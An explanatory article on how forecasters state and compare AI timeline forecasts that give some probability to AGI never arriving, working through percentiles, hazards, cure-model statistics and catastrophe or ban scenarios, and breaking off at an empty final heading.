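# The probability of "never" in AI timeline forecasts: how to state it and how to compare forecasts that contain it

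## What a timeline forecast says, and what "never" can mean in it

An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI first reaches a defined milestone. The milestone is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Forecasters define AGI differently, so a forecast means little without its definition. Survey researchers, forecasting groups and individual AI researchers publish these forecasts, and most readers see them shortened to one year, or to two or three years with a probability for each.

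Many forecasters also think that the milestone may never arrive. A war could end the research, governments could ban it, or the goal could turn out to be impossible for any machine. A forecaster can't assign the probability of these futures to any date, which makes it difficult to answer when someone asks for one.

A forecaster can expect AGI early and still have no year by which it is 90% likely. In January 2023, Samotsvety (2023), a forecasting group whose track record comes mostly from short-range questions on geopolitics and technology, published the AGI forecasts of eight members. The group defined AGI as a system able to pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges try in good faith to tell the machine from a very knowledgeable person who can consult experts. The forecaster listed as F1 gave AGI a 10% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2034, the earliest 50% year in the group. F1's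 entry for the 90% year is "N/A" because, according to a footnote, F1 put the probability that AGI ever arrives at between 80% and 90%, since a catastrophe from which humanity would not recover might come first.

### The basic quantities

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 divides the probability of AGI's arrival as follows. The numbers are invented for easy arithmetic.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that AGI has arrived by the end of it | Chance of arrival in this period if AGI has not come earlier |
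|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2031–2040 | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| 2041–2060 | 20% | 70% | 40% |
| 2061–2100 | 10% | 80% | 33% |
| After 2100 | 5% | 85% | 25% |
| Never | 15% | – | – |

The third column gives the cumulative probability F(t), which is the probability that AI has reached the milestone by date t. It cannot fall as t increases. In this forecast it rises towards a maximum of 85%, called the forecast's ceiling. The remaining 15% is the never probability, q, so the ceiling equals 1 − q.

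A percentile comes from reading the same column in the other direction, from a probability to a date. The 25th percentile is the end of 2030, the 50th percentile, or median, is the end of 2040, and the 80th is the end of 2100. There is no date for the 90th percentile, because the column never reaches 90%, however far it is extended. These are unconditional percentiles, meaning that "never" counts among the possible outcomes.

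People ask for a 90th percentile because the late part of a forecast is often very different from the early part, and the median alone doesn't show this. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland put the 10th percentile for the full automation of coding in mid-2027, the median in mid-2032 and the 90th percentile in 2085. His median is five years after his 10th percentile, but his 90th percentile is more than fifty years after his median.

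The median is also easy to confuse with the mode, the most likely year of arrival. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) describes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI that at least equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode is 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the middle 80% of the distribution runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. A summary that gave only 2028 or only 2030 would be accurate but would leave out that range.

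The mean, an average of the possible dates weighted by their probabilities, works worst of all. If we leave out "never", place each period's arrivals in the table at the middle of the period, and place arrivals after 2100 in 2150, the mean is 2049. Moving that last 5% from 2150 to 2500 raises the mean to 2070, although the median and the forecaster's view of this century are unchanged. If we include "never", we can't calculate the mean, because 15% of the probability has no date. Treating "never" as an infinitely late date makes the mean infinite, which is no more helpful.

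The table's last column shows the hazard, which is the probability that AI reaches the milestone in the next short period given that it has not yet done so. The periods differ in length, so yearly rates are easier to compare. They are about 7% a year up to 2030, 4% in the 2030s, 2.5% from 2041 to 2060 and 1% for the rest of the century. This forecaster thinks that AGI will probably come fairly soon if it comes at all, and that a long wait would suggest some lasting obstacle.

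### Two ways of asking

Forecasters answer a fixed-year question with the probability that the event happens by a given date, and a fixed-probability question with the date by which the event reaches a given probability. The two questions are interchangeable at the median for the forecaster in the table, who gives a 50% probability for the end of 2040 and would give the end of 2040 as the 50% date.

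Forecasts from real respondents can differ by well over a decade because of question wording alone. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. One milestone it asked about was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines accomplishing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, and the other half were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked for years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the same data, reports the raw answers. Researchers asked for the year when HLMI would have a 50% chance gave a median of 20 years ahead, while those asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30%. After fitting curves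 to the answers, Grace and colleagues found the 50% point 17 years away under fixed probabilities and 34 years away under fixed years.

The type of question also determines whether a forecast reveals the probability of never. Someone who thinks AGI is 85% likely to arrive eventually can truthfully answer any fixed-year question, because they can give a probability for any year. But if they answer 80% by 2100, the remaining 20% combines arrival after 2100 with never, and readers can't tell how much belongs to each. A fixed-probability question that asks for the year by which AGI is 90% likely would reveal that they put never above 10%, provided that the person asking accepts "no such year" as an answer.

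Samotsvety asked the same forecasters both types of question. F6 and F7 gave the same probabilities of AGI by fixed years, 65% by 2050 and 80% by 2100, but they differed when asked for the year by which the probability would reach 90%. F7 answered 2250 and F6 answered "N/A". F6, like F1, put the probability of AGI ever arriving between 80% and 90%.

### Four statements that sound alike

Someone who doubts that AGI will arrive may mean any of four things, and people drift between them in conversation.

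"It is impossible" is a claim about what machines can do. A forecaster who is certain of this must give the milestone a probability of zero at every date. Few forecasters are certain, and one who gives impossibility a 5% chance adds five percentage points to the probability of "never".

"It is possible but will not happen" is a claim about how history will go. F1 and F6 both allowed for such futures. In their footnotes, they feared that a catastrophe would stop people from building machines at the level in question, but expressed no doubt that machines could reach it. F6 named existential risks other than misaligned AI, and added that those risks rise as advanced AI comes into use, for example in nuclear command and control.

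Which futures count as "never" depends on how the forecaster defined the milestone. Samotsvety asked when someone develops a qualifying system, so a future in which people learn how to build one but permanently choose not to would count as "never". Grace and colleagues told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. On a natural reading of that instruction, HLMI might count as having arrived in that same future.

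"It will not happen by 2100" covers both arrival after 2100 and no arrival at all. The year 2100 is the horizon date, the last date that a question or forecast covers. Kokotajlo's forecast in the AI Futures Project post of December 2025 included a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. That 6% includes arrival in 2051, so it is not his probability of never. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that in 2021 Lifland gave transformative AI close to a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 and about a two-thirds chance by 2100. The remaining third could be arrival after 2100, no arrival, or some mixture, and the two figures don't show which.

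One forecaster can be more doubtful than another that AGI will arrive this century, yet less doubtful that it will ever arrive. Samotsvety's F9 gave AGI a 67% chance by 2100, the lowest in the group, but named 2250 as the year by which the chance would reach 90%. F1 gave it a 78% chance by 2100 but could not name a 90% year.

The remaining reading, "I never become 90% sure of any date", is the plain meaning of F1's "N/A". It means that today's forecast doesn't reach 90% by any date, and a forecaster can say it and still think AGI is likely to arrive. The forecaster in the table gives AGI an 85% chance of ever arriving and a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2040. This forecast has no 90% date because the probability of arrival never rises above 85%, but it does have an 80% date, the end of 2100.

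The statement means only that, on the evidence available now, F1 gives AGI less than a 90% chance of arriving by any given date, however late. It is not a prediction about how sure F1 will be in the future. If a convincing AGI appeared in 2035, F1 would presumably become sure of it, as would everyone else.

Anyone certain that AGI is impossible must also accept that it will not arrive by 2100 and that there is no date by which it has a 90% chance of arriving. But a forecaster can accept either of these claims without thinking AGI is impossible, so a reader who takes a missing 90th percentile as a sign of deep scepticism misreads the forecaster.

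### Why this matters to readers of forecasts

People who report forecasts usually lead with a year and often omit the probability of never. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives 2050 in a heading as the experts' median forecast for AGI. The institute had asked how likely it was that most of its expert panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. The experts' median answer to the first question was 80%. The year 2050 answers only the second, so it is a percentile given arrival and excludes every future in which the panel does not agree by 2100. A person who held both median answers would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050. The experts' 75% date, also given arrival, was 2065, which would make the overall chance by then 60%. That person would therefore put the date for a 50% chance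 of AGI between 2050 and 2065.

That 2050 and two other well-known headline years are answers to different questions. The 50% years of Samotsvety's eight forecasters average 2041, and Grace and colleagues reported a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Samotsvety's forecasters counted futures lost to catastrophe, whereas Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Such an instruction, an assumption clause, removes some of the futures that made F1 answer "N/A". The definitions also differ. The Forecasting Research Institute required a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks and at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Three years also separate its survey from the other two. The nine-year gap between 2041 and 2050 is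 therefore weak evidence of who expects AGI sooner.

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers, including *The Guardian* and *The Independent*, had compared the old modal year from *AI 2027* with newer figures based on medians. Some coverage also implied that the forecasters had once been confident of 2027. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out in April 2025 and December 2030 by January 2026, so it had moved by somewhat less than three years. Measuring from the modal year of 2027 makes the shift look a year longer. The probability of "never" played no part in this error, but it can lead to similar ones, because readers can't tell from a year alone what kind of number it is.

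Ord thinks most people hear a named year as the point after which they can complain that the prediction failed. Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the curve instead of the 50% year alone, for example a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 for the automation of all tasks or occupations. This is clearly better because it shows the spread, but it doesn't show whether the curve keeps rising after 2103 or has nearly stopped.

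Even careful forecasters can include a probability of never in their individual answers and then leave it out of their summary. Samotsvety listed a mean 90% year of 2164 for the group. The mean comes to 2164 only if it covers the six people who gave a year and omits F1 and F6, whose 50% years were the earliest in the group.

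## How a never probability changes the shape of a forecast

Simple arithmetic explains why F1 has no 90% year once we split a forecast into two judgements, whether AI will ever reach the milestone and when it will if it does. The never probability, q, is the probability that AI never reaches it. G(t) is the probability that AI reaches it by date t, given that it eventually does. Because G excludes "never", it rises to 100% over time.

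For the milestone to arrive by date t, it must arrive at some date, which has probability 1 − q, and that date must be no later than t, which then has probability G(t). The futures in which it never arrives add nothing. Multiplying the two probabilities gives

F(t) = (1 − q) × G(t)

F has the same shape as G, but every value is multiplied by 1 − q, so F approaches a ceiling of 1 − q as G approaches 100%. In the invented forecast above, q is 15%, so dividing F by 0.85 gives a G of 29% at the end of 2030, 59% at the end of 2040 and 94% at the end of 2100.

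Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI, if it ever arrives, has a 50% chance of arriving within 10 years, and that the remaining probability halves with each further decade. Then G(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/10), with t in years from today, and G is 50% after 10 years, 75% after 20 and 87.5% after 30. If q, the probability of never, is 20%, then F, the overall probability that AGI has arrived, is 40%, 60% and 70% at the same dates and rises ever more slowly towards 80%.

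### Converting percentiles

If p is a percentile level written as a fraction (0.9 for the 90th percentile), F reaches p when (1 − q) × G(t) = p. The unconditional percentile at level p is therefore the date at which G reaches p/(1 − q).

With q at 20%, the unconditional median is the date at which G reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. In the example, 2^(−t/10) is then 0.375, so t is 14.2 years. The same steps give a general formula for this curve, t = 10 × log₂[(1 − q)/(1 − q − p)], which gives the following dates in years from today.

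| Never probability q | Ceiling | 10th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.5 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 33.2 |
| 5% | 95% | 1.6 | 10.8 | 22.5 | 42.5 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.7 | 11.7 | 25.8 | none |
| 20% | 80% | 1.9 | 14.2 | 40.0 | none |
| 40% | 60% | 2.6 | 25.8 | none | none |
| 50% | 50% | 3.2 | none | none | none |

If p is greater than 1 − q, then p/(1 − q) is greater than 1. G is at most 1, so no date satisfies the equation and the percentile doesn't exist.

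When p equals 1 − q exactly, the percentile exists only if G reaches 100% at some finite date. In the example, G approaches 100% but never reaches it, so with q at 10% there is no 90th percentile. F is 89.9% after 98 years and 89.9999% after 200. If a forecaster is instead sure that AGI will come within 50 years or not at all, G reaches 100% in year 50, and with q at 10% the 90th percentile is at most 50 years away. The distinction rarely matters in practice, because nobody knows their own q to the nearest percentage point. On the curve in the table, the 90th percentile is 65 years away if q is 9% and doesn't exist if q is 10%.

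High percentiles are far more sensitive to q than low ones. Raising q from zero to 5% delays the 10th percentile by about a month, the median by about nine months and the 90th percentile by more than nine years. Because of the division by 0.95, the new 10th percentile falls where the original curve reaches 10.5%, and the new 90th percentile falls where it reaches 94.7%. The curve is so flat at that end that it takes years to rise the extra 4.7 points. Raising q again from 5% to 10%, perhaps after a government proposes a permanent ban, moves the median by less than a year but leaves the forecast without a 90th percentile. A reader who saw only the 90th percentile might therefore overestimate how much the forecaster's views had changed.

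A never probability delays the late percentiles more when the curve has a longer tail. For example, G(t) = t/(t + 10) also has a median of 10 years but approaches 1 much more slowly. Its 90th percentile is 90 years away when q is zero and 180 years away when q is 5%.

Dividing a forecast's unconditional probability by its ceiling converts it back to a probability given arrival. F1's rounded range for the ceiling is 80% to 90%, so its 50% by 2034 becomes 56% to 63% given arrival, which puts its median given arrival somewhat earlier than 2034. Its 78% by 2100 becomes 87% given arrival if the ceiling is 90%, and 97.5% if the ceiling is 80%. The probability that arrival comes after 2100, given that it comes at all, could therefore be anywhere from 2.5% to 13%.

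### What happens to the mean

Medical statisticians face the same problem with patients who never relapse, and they often set the relapse time for those patients to infinity. *A support vector machine-based cure rate model for interval censored data* writes a patient's event time as T = J × T* + (1 − J) × ∞, where J is 1 if the patient will have the event, at time T*, and 0 if not. Zero times infinity counts as zero.

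If "never" counts as an infinitely late date, the mean of a timeline forecast is (1 − q) times the mean of G, plus q times infinity, where q is the probability of "never" and G is the distribution of dates if the event does happen. The mean is therefore infinite even if q is only 0.1%. The median is still a finite date as long as q is below 50%, because finding it only requires ranking "never" after every date.

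People who want an average can use the mean given arrival, which is the mean of G alone. For the ten-year curve it is 14.4 years, later than the median because a few arrivals come very late. It stays at 14.4 years whether q is 1% or 90%, so it gives no information about whether AGI will arrive.

The restricted mean does depend on q. It is the expected number of years without AGI between now and a chosen horizon date, so every later arrival, and every "never", counts as if it fell on the horizon date. With a horizon of 50 years, G alone has a restricted mean of 14.0 years. If q is 20%, the restricted mean is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 14.0, or 21.2 years, and if q is 40% it is 28.4 years.

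A restricted mean could help a pension fund planner, who may need to know how many of the next 50 years to expect without AGI. It is not a forecast of the arrival date, and it cannot be interpreted without its horizon. With q still at 20%, extending the horizon from 50 to 100 years raises the restricted mean from 21.2 to 31.5 years, although the forecaster's beliefs are the same.

### Why the hazard falls

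In the ten-year example, the hazard is constant among futures in which AGI eventually arrives, with 6.7% of the remaining arrivals happening each year. But when q is above zero, the overall hazard falls towards zero, as a count of 1,000 imagined futures with q at 20% shows.

| Years from today | Futures with AGI still to come | Futures in which it never comes | Chance of AGI in the next year, if it has not yet come |
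|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 200 | 5.4% |
| 10 | 400 | 200 | 4.5% |
| 20 | 200 | 200 | 3.3% |
| 30 | 100 | 200 | 2.2% |
| 50 | 25 | 200 | 0.7% |

The overall hazard is 6.7% multiplied by the share of the remaining futures in which AGI is still to come. That share shrinks because arrivals remove futures from the second column but not the third. Putter and Andersen (*No cure for cure models*, 2026) derive the same relation for patients and describe the overall hazard as "progressively dragged down" below the hazard of those who can still relapse.

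A falling hazard in a published forecast may therefore have little to do with research getting harder. In the invented forecast with a q of 15%, the yearly hazard falls from about 7% to 1%, but among futures in which AGI eventually arrives, it falls only from about 8% to just under 3%.

The hazard can fall toward zero even when the never probability, q, is zero. For the long-tailed curve G(t) = t/(t + 10), the hazard is 1/(t + 10), which falls from 10% a year at the start to 1% a year after 90 years. With q at zero, F still reaches every level below 100%. The never probability depends on the hazard added up over all future time. If that total is infinite, F rises to 100%, and if it is a finite number H, the never probability is e^(−H), where e is about 2.718.

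### Defective distributions

Probabilists call a distribution defective, or improper, if its probabilities over all finite values add up to less than 1. Any timeline forecast with q above zero is defective in this sense, because its probabilities over all finite dates add up to 1 − q. The term is not a criticism, and such distributions arise naturally from questions about when something first happens.

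For example, a walker who steps forward with probability 1/3 and back with probability 2/3 may never get ahead of the starting point. Let x be the probability that the walker ever gets one step ahead. The first step achieves this with probability 1/3. Otherwise, the walker is one step behind and must gain two steps, which has probability x². So x = 1/3 + (2/3)x². The solutions are 1/2 and 1, and the backward drift rules out 1. The probabilities of first getting ahead at each possible time therefore add up to 1/2, and the remaining 1/2 is the probability of never getting ahead.

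In the continuous version, the inverse Gaussian distribution describes when a randomly moving particle first reaches a given point. *Regression Analysis of Cure Rate Models with Competing Risks* (2024) explains that this distribution becomes defective when its shape parameter is negative. A negative value corresponds to a particle that drifts away from the point.

Another standard case, the defective Gompertz distribution, bears more directly on forecasting. *The Bivariate Defective Gompertz Distribution Based on Clayton Copula* (2020) credits it to Cantor and Shuster in 1992. The hazard starts at a rate α and shrinks exponentially at a rate β, so the total hazard is α/β and the never probability is e^(−α/β). If a forecaster starts at 8% a year and halves the rate every 14 years, the total hazard is about 1.6, and the forecaster has given "never" a probability of about 20%, perhaps without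 noticing. Starting at 4% a year with the same rate of decline raises the never probability to about 45%.

*Competing-Risk Cure Models* (2026), a review of statistical methods, distinguishes the defective approach from models with a separate number for the probability that the event never happens. Under the defective approach, that probability comes only from the tail of the chosen curve. This is a drawback for AI forecasts because a forecaster who wants to change q must also change the yearly chances, including those for the next few years. With F(t) = (1 − q) × G(t), the forecaster can judge "never" and timing separately.

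### Cure models in medicine

Cancer researchers have used the same formula since the 1940s. *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis* (Maller, Resnick and colleagues, 2024) traces it to a 1949 paper by Boag, who collected patient records from several treatment centres in England. The survival times of patients who died of their cancer followed a lognormal curve fairly well. Boag argued that a sample of patients treated early would show a similar curve, plus a large group who were still alive and free of symptoms ten years later. He therefore modelled the survival times of 121 women with breast cancer using a lognormal curve with part of its probability placed at infinity. From the same records, Maller and colleagues estimate that 30% of the women were cured (95% confidence interval 19% to 48%).

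Berkson and Gage (1952), in *Survival Curve for Cancer Patients Following Treatment*, fitted a two-parameter curve to patients with breast or stomach cancer, separating those whose cancer had spread from those whose cancer had not. The fits were good apart from some systematic deviations. Putter and Andersen name this paper as one of the two in which the mixture cure model originated, and also refer readers to Farewell's 1982 paper on mixture models for long-term survivors. In the now-standard version, the probability of cure varies with characteristics such as age.

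Medical papers usually state the model in terms of survival, S(t), the probability that a patient has not had the event by time t. If q is the cured share and S_u(t) is survival among the uncured, the model in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) can be written as S(t) = q + (1 − q) × S_u(t). Subtracting both sides from 1 gives F(t) = (1 − q) × G(t) again.

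The same algebra applies to AI forecasts, but the same kind of evidence isn't available. A cured share is a proportion of many patients, and a long flat stretch at the end of their survival curve is a sign that some of them are cured. AGI will arrive once or not at all, so there is no comparable curve from which to estimate q, which is one person's degree of belief. Even with patients, an event that comes late can be mistaken for one that will never come. The curve for Boag's patients is flat after about 90 months except for one death at 120.6 months.

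Putter and Andersen object to most medical uses of cure models, and one of their objections matters for AI forecasts. They examined 1,406 leukaemia patients who had received bone marrow transplants, of whom 154 relapsed and 343 died in remission. A cure model that treated those deaths as if the patients had left the study estimated the probability of cure at 84% for patients aged 30 or under and 87% for older ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but it suggested that older patients were, if anything, more likely to be cured. The better explanation was that older patients more often died before they could relapse.

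A catastrophe that permanently ends AI research is a competing event of the same kind, and a forecaster can make a similar mistake with it by estimating when AGI would arrive in a world without catastrophes, using that curve as G, and multiplying it by 1 − q. Suppose that AGI has a constant hazard, with a median of 10 years if there are no catastrophes, and that catastrophe has a constant hazard one quarter as large. AGI then comes first with probability 80%, so q is 20%. But catastrophes prevent a larger share of late arrivals than of early ones, because a late arrival requires the world to avoid catastrophe for longer, so the median among the remaining arrivals is 8 years. The unconditional median is 11.3 years, whereas multiplying the catastrophe-free curve by 0.8 would give 14.2.

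### Fitting a curve that must reach 100%

Analysts often have only a few answers from each forecaster and fit a smooth curve through them. Most standard curves rise to 100%, because classical survival analysis assumes that everyone eventually has the event, as *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal Measurements and Time-to-event Outcomes Using BUGS* (2024) points out. The gamma curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to their survey answers also rise to 100%. Maller and colleagues warn that ignoring cured patients, who will never have the event, can lead to biased and misleading conclusions. Fitting a standard curve to a forecast that levels off below 100% carries the same risk.

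The forecaster with a q of 20% and a ten-year median given arrival puts the probability of arrival within 10, 20 and 50 years at 40%, 60% and 77.5%. An analyst who has only these three answers might fit the curve t/(t + 15), which matches the first exactly and the other two to within three percentage points.

| Years from today | Forecaster's probability | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 40% |
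| 20 | 60% | 57% |
| 50 | 77.5% | 77% |
| 100 | 80% | 87% |
| 200 | 80% | 93% |

The fitted curve stays close to the forecast for the first 50 years, with a median of 15 years compared with the forecaster's 14.2. After that, it overstates the forecaster's confidence. The curve reaches 90% at 135 years, but the forecaster's own cumulative probability never gets that high.

Asking about more distant dates can make the fit worse. The forecaster's probability barely changes between 50 and 200 years, and a curve that must reach 100% can be that flat only if most of its rise comes before then. The log-logistic curve, a more flexible version of the one above, can match the 50-year and 200-year answers, but it then gives AGI a 74% chance within 10 years, compared with the forecaster's 40%.

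The median can also be an artefact of the fit. A forecaster with a q of 60% and the same G would answer 20% for 10 years and 39% for 50 years, and would have no median. A log-logistic curve through those two answers has a median about 110 years away. The curve implies that AGI is certain to arrive but will probably take a long time, whereas the forecaster thinks that AGI will probably never arrive but would come fairly soon if it did.

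An analyst can avoid forcing the curve to 100% by multiplying it by 1 − q, where q is the probability of "never", and estimating q along with the curve's other parameters. Three answers are a weak basis for that estimate, and even large medical datasets can give unstable results. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a study by Othus and colleagues, who fitted cure models to six cancer trials at two follow-up times. The early estimates of mean survival could differ meaningfully from the later ones, in no predictable direction. When the data are a forecaster's answers, the analyst can instead ask the forecaster for q.

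## Where the never probability comes from and how large it should be

To estimate q, the never probability, a forecaster has to ask what could permanently prevent the milestone. AGI may be impossible, or possible but beyond anything people manage to build. A catastrophe may end the effort, or governments may ban it permanently. People may build a capable machine but never agree that it meets the definition. The forecaster's model may also leave out some obstacle. Much of the evidence usually offered for "never" supports only a late arrival.

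### Arguments that machines cannot do it

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is mathematically impossible. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings, and mathematics can model such systems only partially. They conclude that no program can reproduce what such a system does.

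The formal part of the argument concerns ergodic processes, in which the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith give an example of a non-ergodic process, a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round. Machine learning relies on training data resembling the data the system later handles. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic, so this condition always fails.

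The usual reply is that the brain is a finite physical system governed by physical laws. According to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate any such system to any desired precision, so nothing in principle stops a machine from doing what a brain does. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture. They add that a simulation would need the exact starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure, and that even a perfect copy of one brain would not predict an open environment.

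Those answers are strong against a plan to copy a brain particle by particle, but developers don't build AI systems that way. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain is material and that it copes with non-ergodic situations without preparation. Evolution produced the brain without a mathematical model of anything. If training data don't resemble later conditions, a system is no longer guaranteed to perform well, but this doesn't prove that it will perform badly. They also review flaws in well-known AI benchmarks, but concede that these flaws cannot show that AGI is impossible. Their thesis implies that machines will fail on constantly renewed tests whose material is absent from their training, and a forecaster can watch for that.

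Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make a narrower argument, about learning from data, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They claim to prove that building human-like AI from data is intractable, meaning that the computation required grows too fast for any realistic computer. In their setup, a developer receives samples of situations paired with human behaviour and must find a program of limited size that chooses suitable behaviour noticeably more often than chance. They argue that a method for doing this would also solve a problem known to be hard, that of distinguishing datasets that some small program predicts perfectly from datasets that no small program predicts much better than chance.

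Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the proof's flaw to the data it allows. The proof permits almost any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, but human behaviour is highly structured. Human chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. The proof therefore shows that no method can learn every such distribution, which was already well known, but not whether a method can learn the distribution of human behaviour. Guerzhoy points out that the same reasoning would make it intractable to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, which computers already do. Neerlandistiek (2024), an online journal of Dutch studies, includes the crucial condition that the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

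Learning methods succeed when their built-in biases suit the problem, and Guerzhoy allows that people may never find the right biases for AGI. AGI would then be beyond human means, though not impossible.

*Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2025) models such a search mathematically. A researcher faces a range of projects with steadily rising costs. At most one of them works, and possibly none does. Each failure makes any given remaining project more likely to succeed, if success is possible at all, but the remaining projects cost more. Once the search has started, the best plan is to keep going until a project works, but with less and less effort. The search may then go on forever, and the researcher never gets through the whole range. Continued research therefore doesn't prove that the goal is achievable. The model is abstract, though, and provides no probability for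 AGI.

### Catastrophe, and a model with two hazards

Two Samotsvety forecasters, F1 and F6, put the ceiling at 80% to 90% because of catastrophes. The group's earlier forecasts allow a check on this. In late 2022 it gave transformative AI an 81% chance by 2100 if no catastrophe came first. It also gave AGI a 73% chance by 2100, without that condition. If the two milestones were the same, the probability of a catastrophe coming first would be 1 − 0.73/0.81, or about 10%. The definitions differed somewhat, so this is only a rough estimate.

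In a simple model, AGI has a constant hazard of 5% a year, and a permanent stop, such as a catastrophe from which research never recovers, has a constant hazard of 0.5% a year. AGI never arrives if the stop comes first. Because arrival is ten times as likely as a stop at any moment, the stop has a 1 in 11 chance of coming first. The never probability is therefore 0.5/5.5, or about 9%.

In general, if a is the arrival hazard and s is the hazard of a permanent stop, then

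F(t) = [a/(a + s)] × (1 − e^(−(a + s)t))

Fitting the model to F1's forecast, with the ceiling at 80% and a 50% chance of AGI by 2034, gives 37% by 2030, 73% by 2050 and 80% by 2100, close to F1's own answers of 39%, 75% and 78%. The arrival hazard is then about 7% a year and the stop hazard about 1.8%. At that stop hazard, an unrecoverable catastrophe has about one chance in six of happening within a decade if AGI does not come first. With the ceiling at 90%, the stop hazard falls to about 0.7% a year, which many readers will still find high. Stating F1's doubt as a yearly rate makes it easier to compare with other estimates of catastrophic risk.

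Real stop hazards are unlikely to be constant. F6 expected them to rise as advanced AI came into use, but they might fall after the world survived a dangerous period. If the 0.5% hazard disappeared after 30 years, the never probability in the example would fall only from 9.1% to 7.3%, because most futures would already have ended in AGI or a stop by then.

### "Given that it arrives" and "assuming no disruption"

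The same two hazards produce three different medians, depending on what the forecaster sets aside.

| What the forecast covers | Ceiling | Median, years from today | 90th percentile, years from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only futures in which AGI arrives | 100% | 12.6 | 41.9 |
| A world in which no stop can occur | 100% | 13.9 | 46.1 |
| All futures | 91% | 14.5 | 83.7 |

The median given arrival is the earliest because stops, like the catastrophes in the earlier example, prevent a larger share of late arrivals than of early ones. Here they prevent about 2% of the arrivals that would otherwise come in year 5 and about 22% of those in year 50.

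An assumption clause changes which futures are possible instead of selecting among them. If the forecaster assumes that no stop can happen, the late arrivals that stops would have prevented are counted, and the median moves from 12.6 to 13.9 years. No futures then end in "never", and the median is still earlier than the unconditional one.

The wording of a condition can blur the difference between assuming that transformative AI arrives and assuming a world without catastrophes. Samotsvety's 81% forecast is conditional on no catastrophe coming before transformative AI. Read literally, this excludes only the futures in which a catastrophe comes first. Over an unlimited period, and with no other cause of "never", that is the same as assuming that transformative AI arrives. But a forecaster may well imagine a world without catastrophes instead.

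A forecast's assumptions can also exclude events that would only delay AI. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, forecast when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI system that codes better than a leading company's best engineer and works much faster and more cheaply. They assume no large-scale catastrophe, no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves, and no significant disruption to supply chains. A two-year chip shortage would violate the last assumption, but a superhuman coder would still be possible. Samotsvety noted that its 2030 forecast depends heavily on whether China blockades or invades Taiwan, and guessed that AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely without such a conflict. If that is a proportional increase, the group's mean would rise from 31% to about 37%. Such a conflict could delay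 AGI from 2029 to 2035 and leave q almost unchanged.

An assumption clause usually doesn't remove doubts about feasibility, however. If the forecaster in the example also thinks there is a 5% chance that AGI is impossible, the ceiling in a world without stops is 95%, and the 90th percentile is 59 years away. With stops included, the ceiling is 86%, so there is no 90th percentile. A forecast made under an assumption clause can still have a never probability, so it is a mistake to read its median as a median given arrival.

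### A pause is not a permanent stop

AI companies' pauses in training and the calls for slower development in 2026 are much better evidence for delay than for "never". A company that pauses until it has better safeguards expects to resume, and people who call for a slower pace are asking for AGI to arrive later. A permanent stop requires every government and company able to build AGI, and all their successors, to refrain even if the cost of building it falls.

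The two-hazard model shows how differently delays and bans affect a forecast.

| Change to the example | Never probability | Unconditional median, years from today |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 14.5 |
| A certain ten-year halt, starting now | 13.5% | 25.7 |
| A 5% chance of a permanent ban, starting now | 13.6% | 15.7 |
| A 5% chance of a ban with a repeal hazard of 2% a year | 10.0% | 15.5 |

The ten-year halt raises the never probability, q, because the 0.5% stop hazard continues while AGI is delayed. If part of that hazard comes from AI itself, as F6 believed, a halt would raise q by less and might lower it. The halt and the small chance of a permanent ban lead to nearly the same q, but their medians are ten years apart, so readers can't tell from q alone which one a forecaster has in mind.

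A ban with a constant 2% chance of repeal each year lasts 50 years on average, but it adds only about one percentage point to q in the table, compared with four and a half for a permanent ban. To attribute a large part of q to political choice, a forecaster needs a reason to think that the choice would hold indefinitely, or until a catastrophe made it permanent.

### A definition that nobody judges to be met

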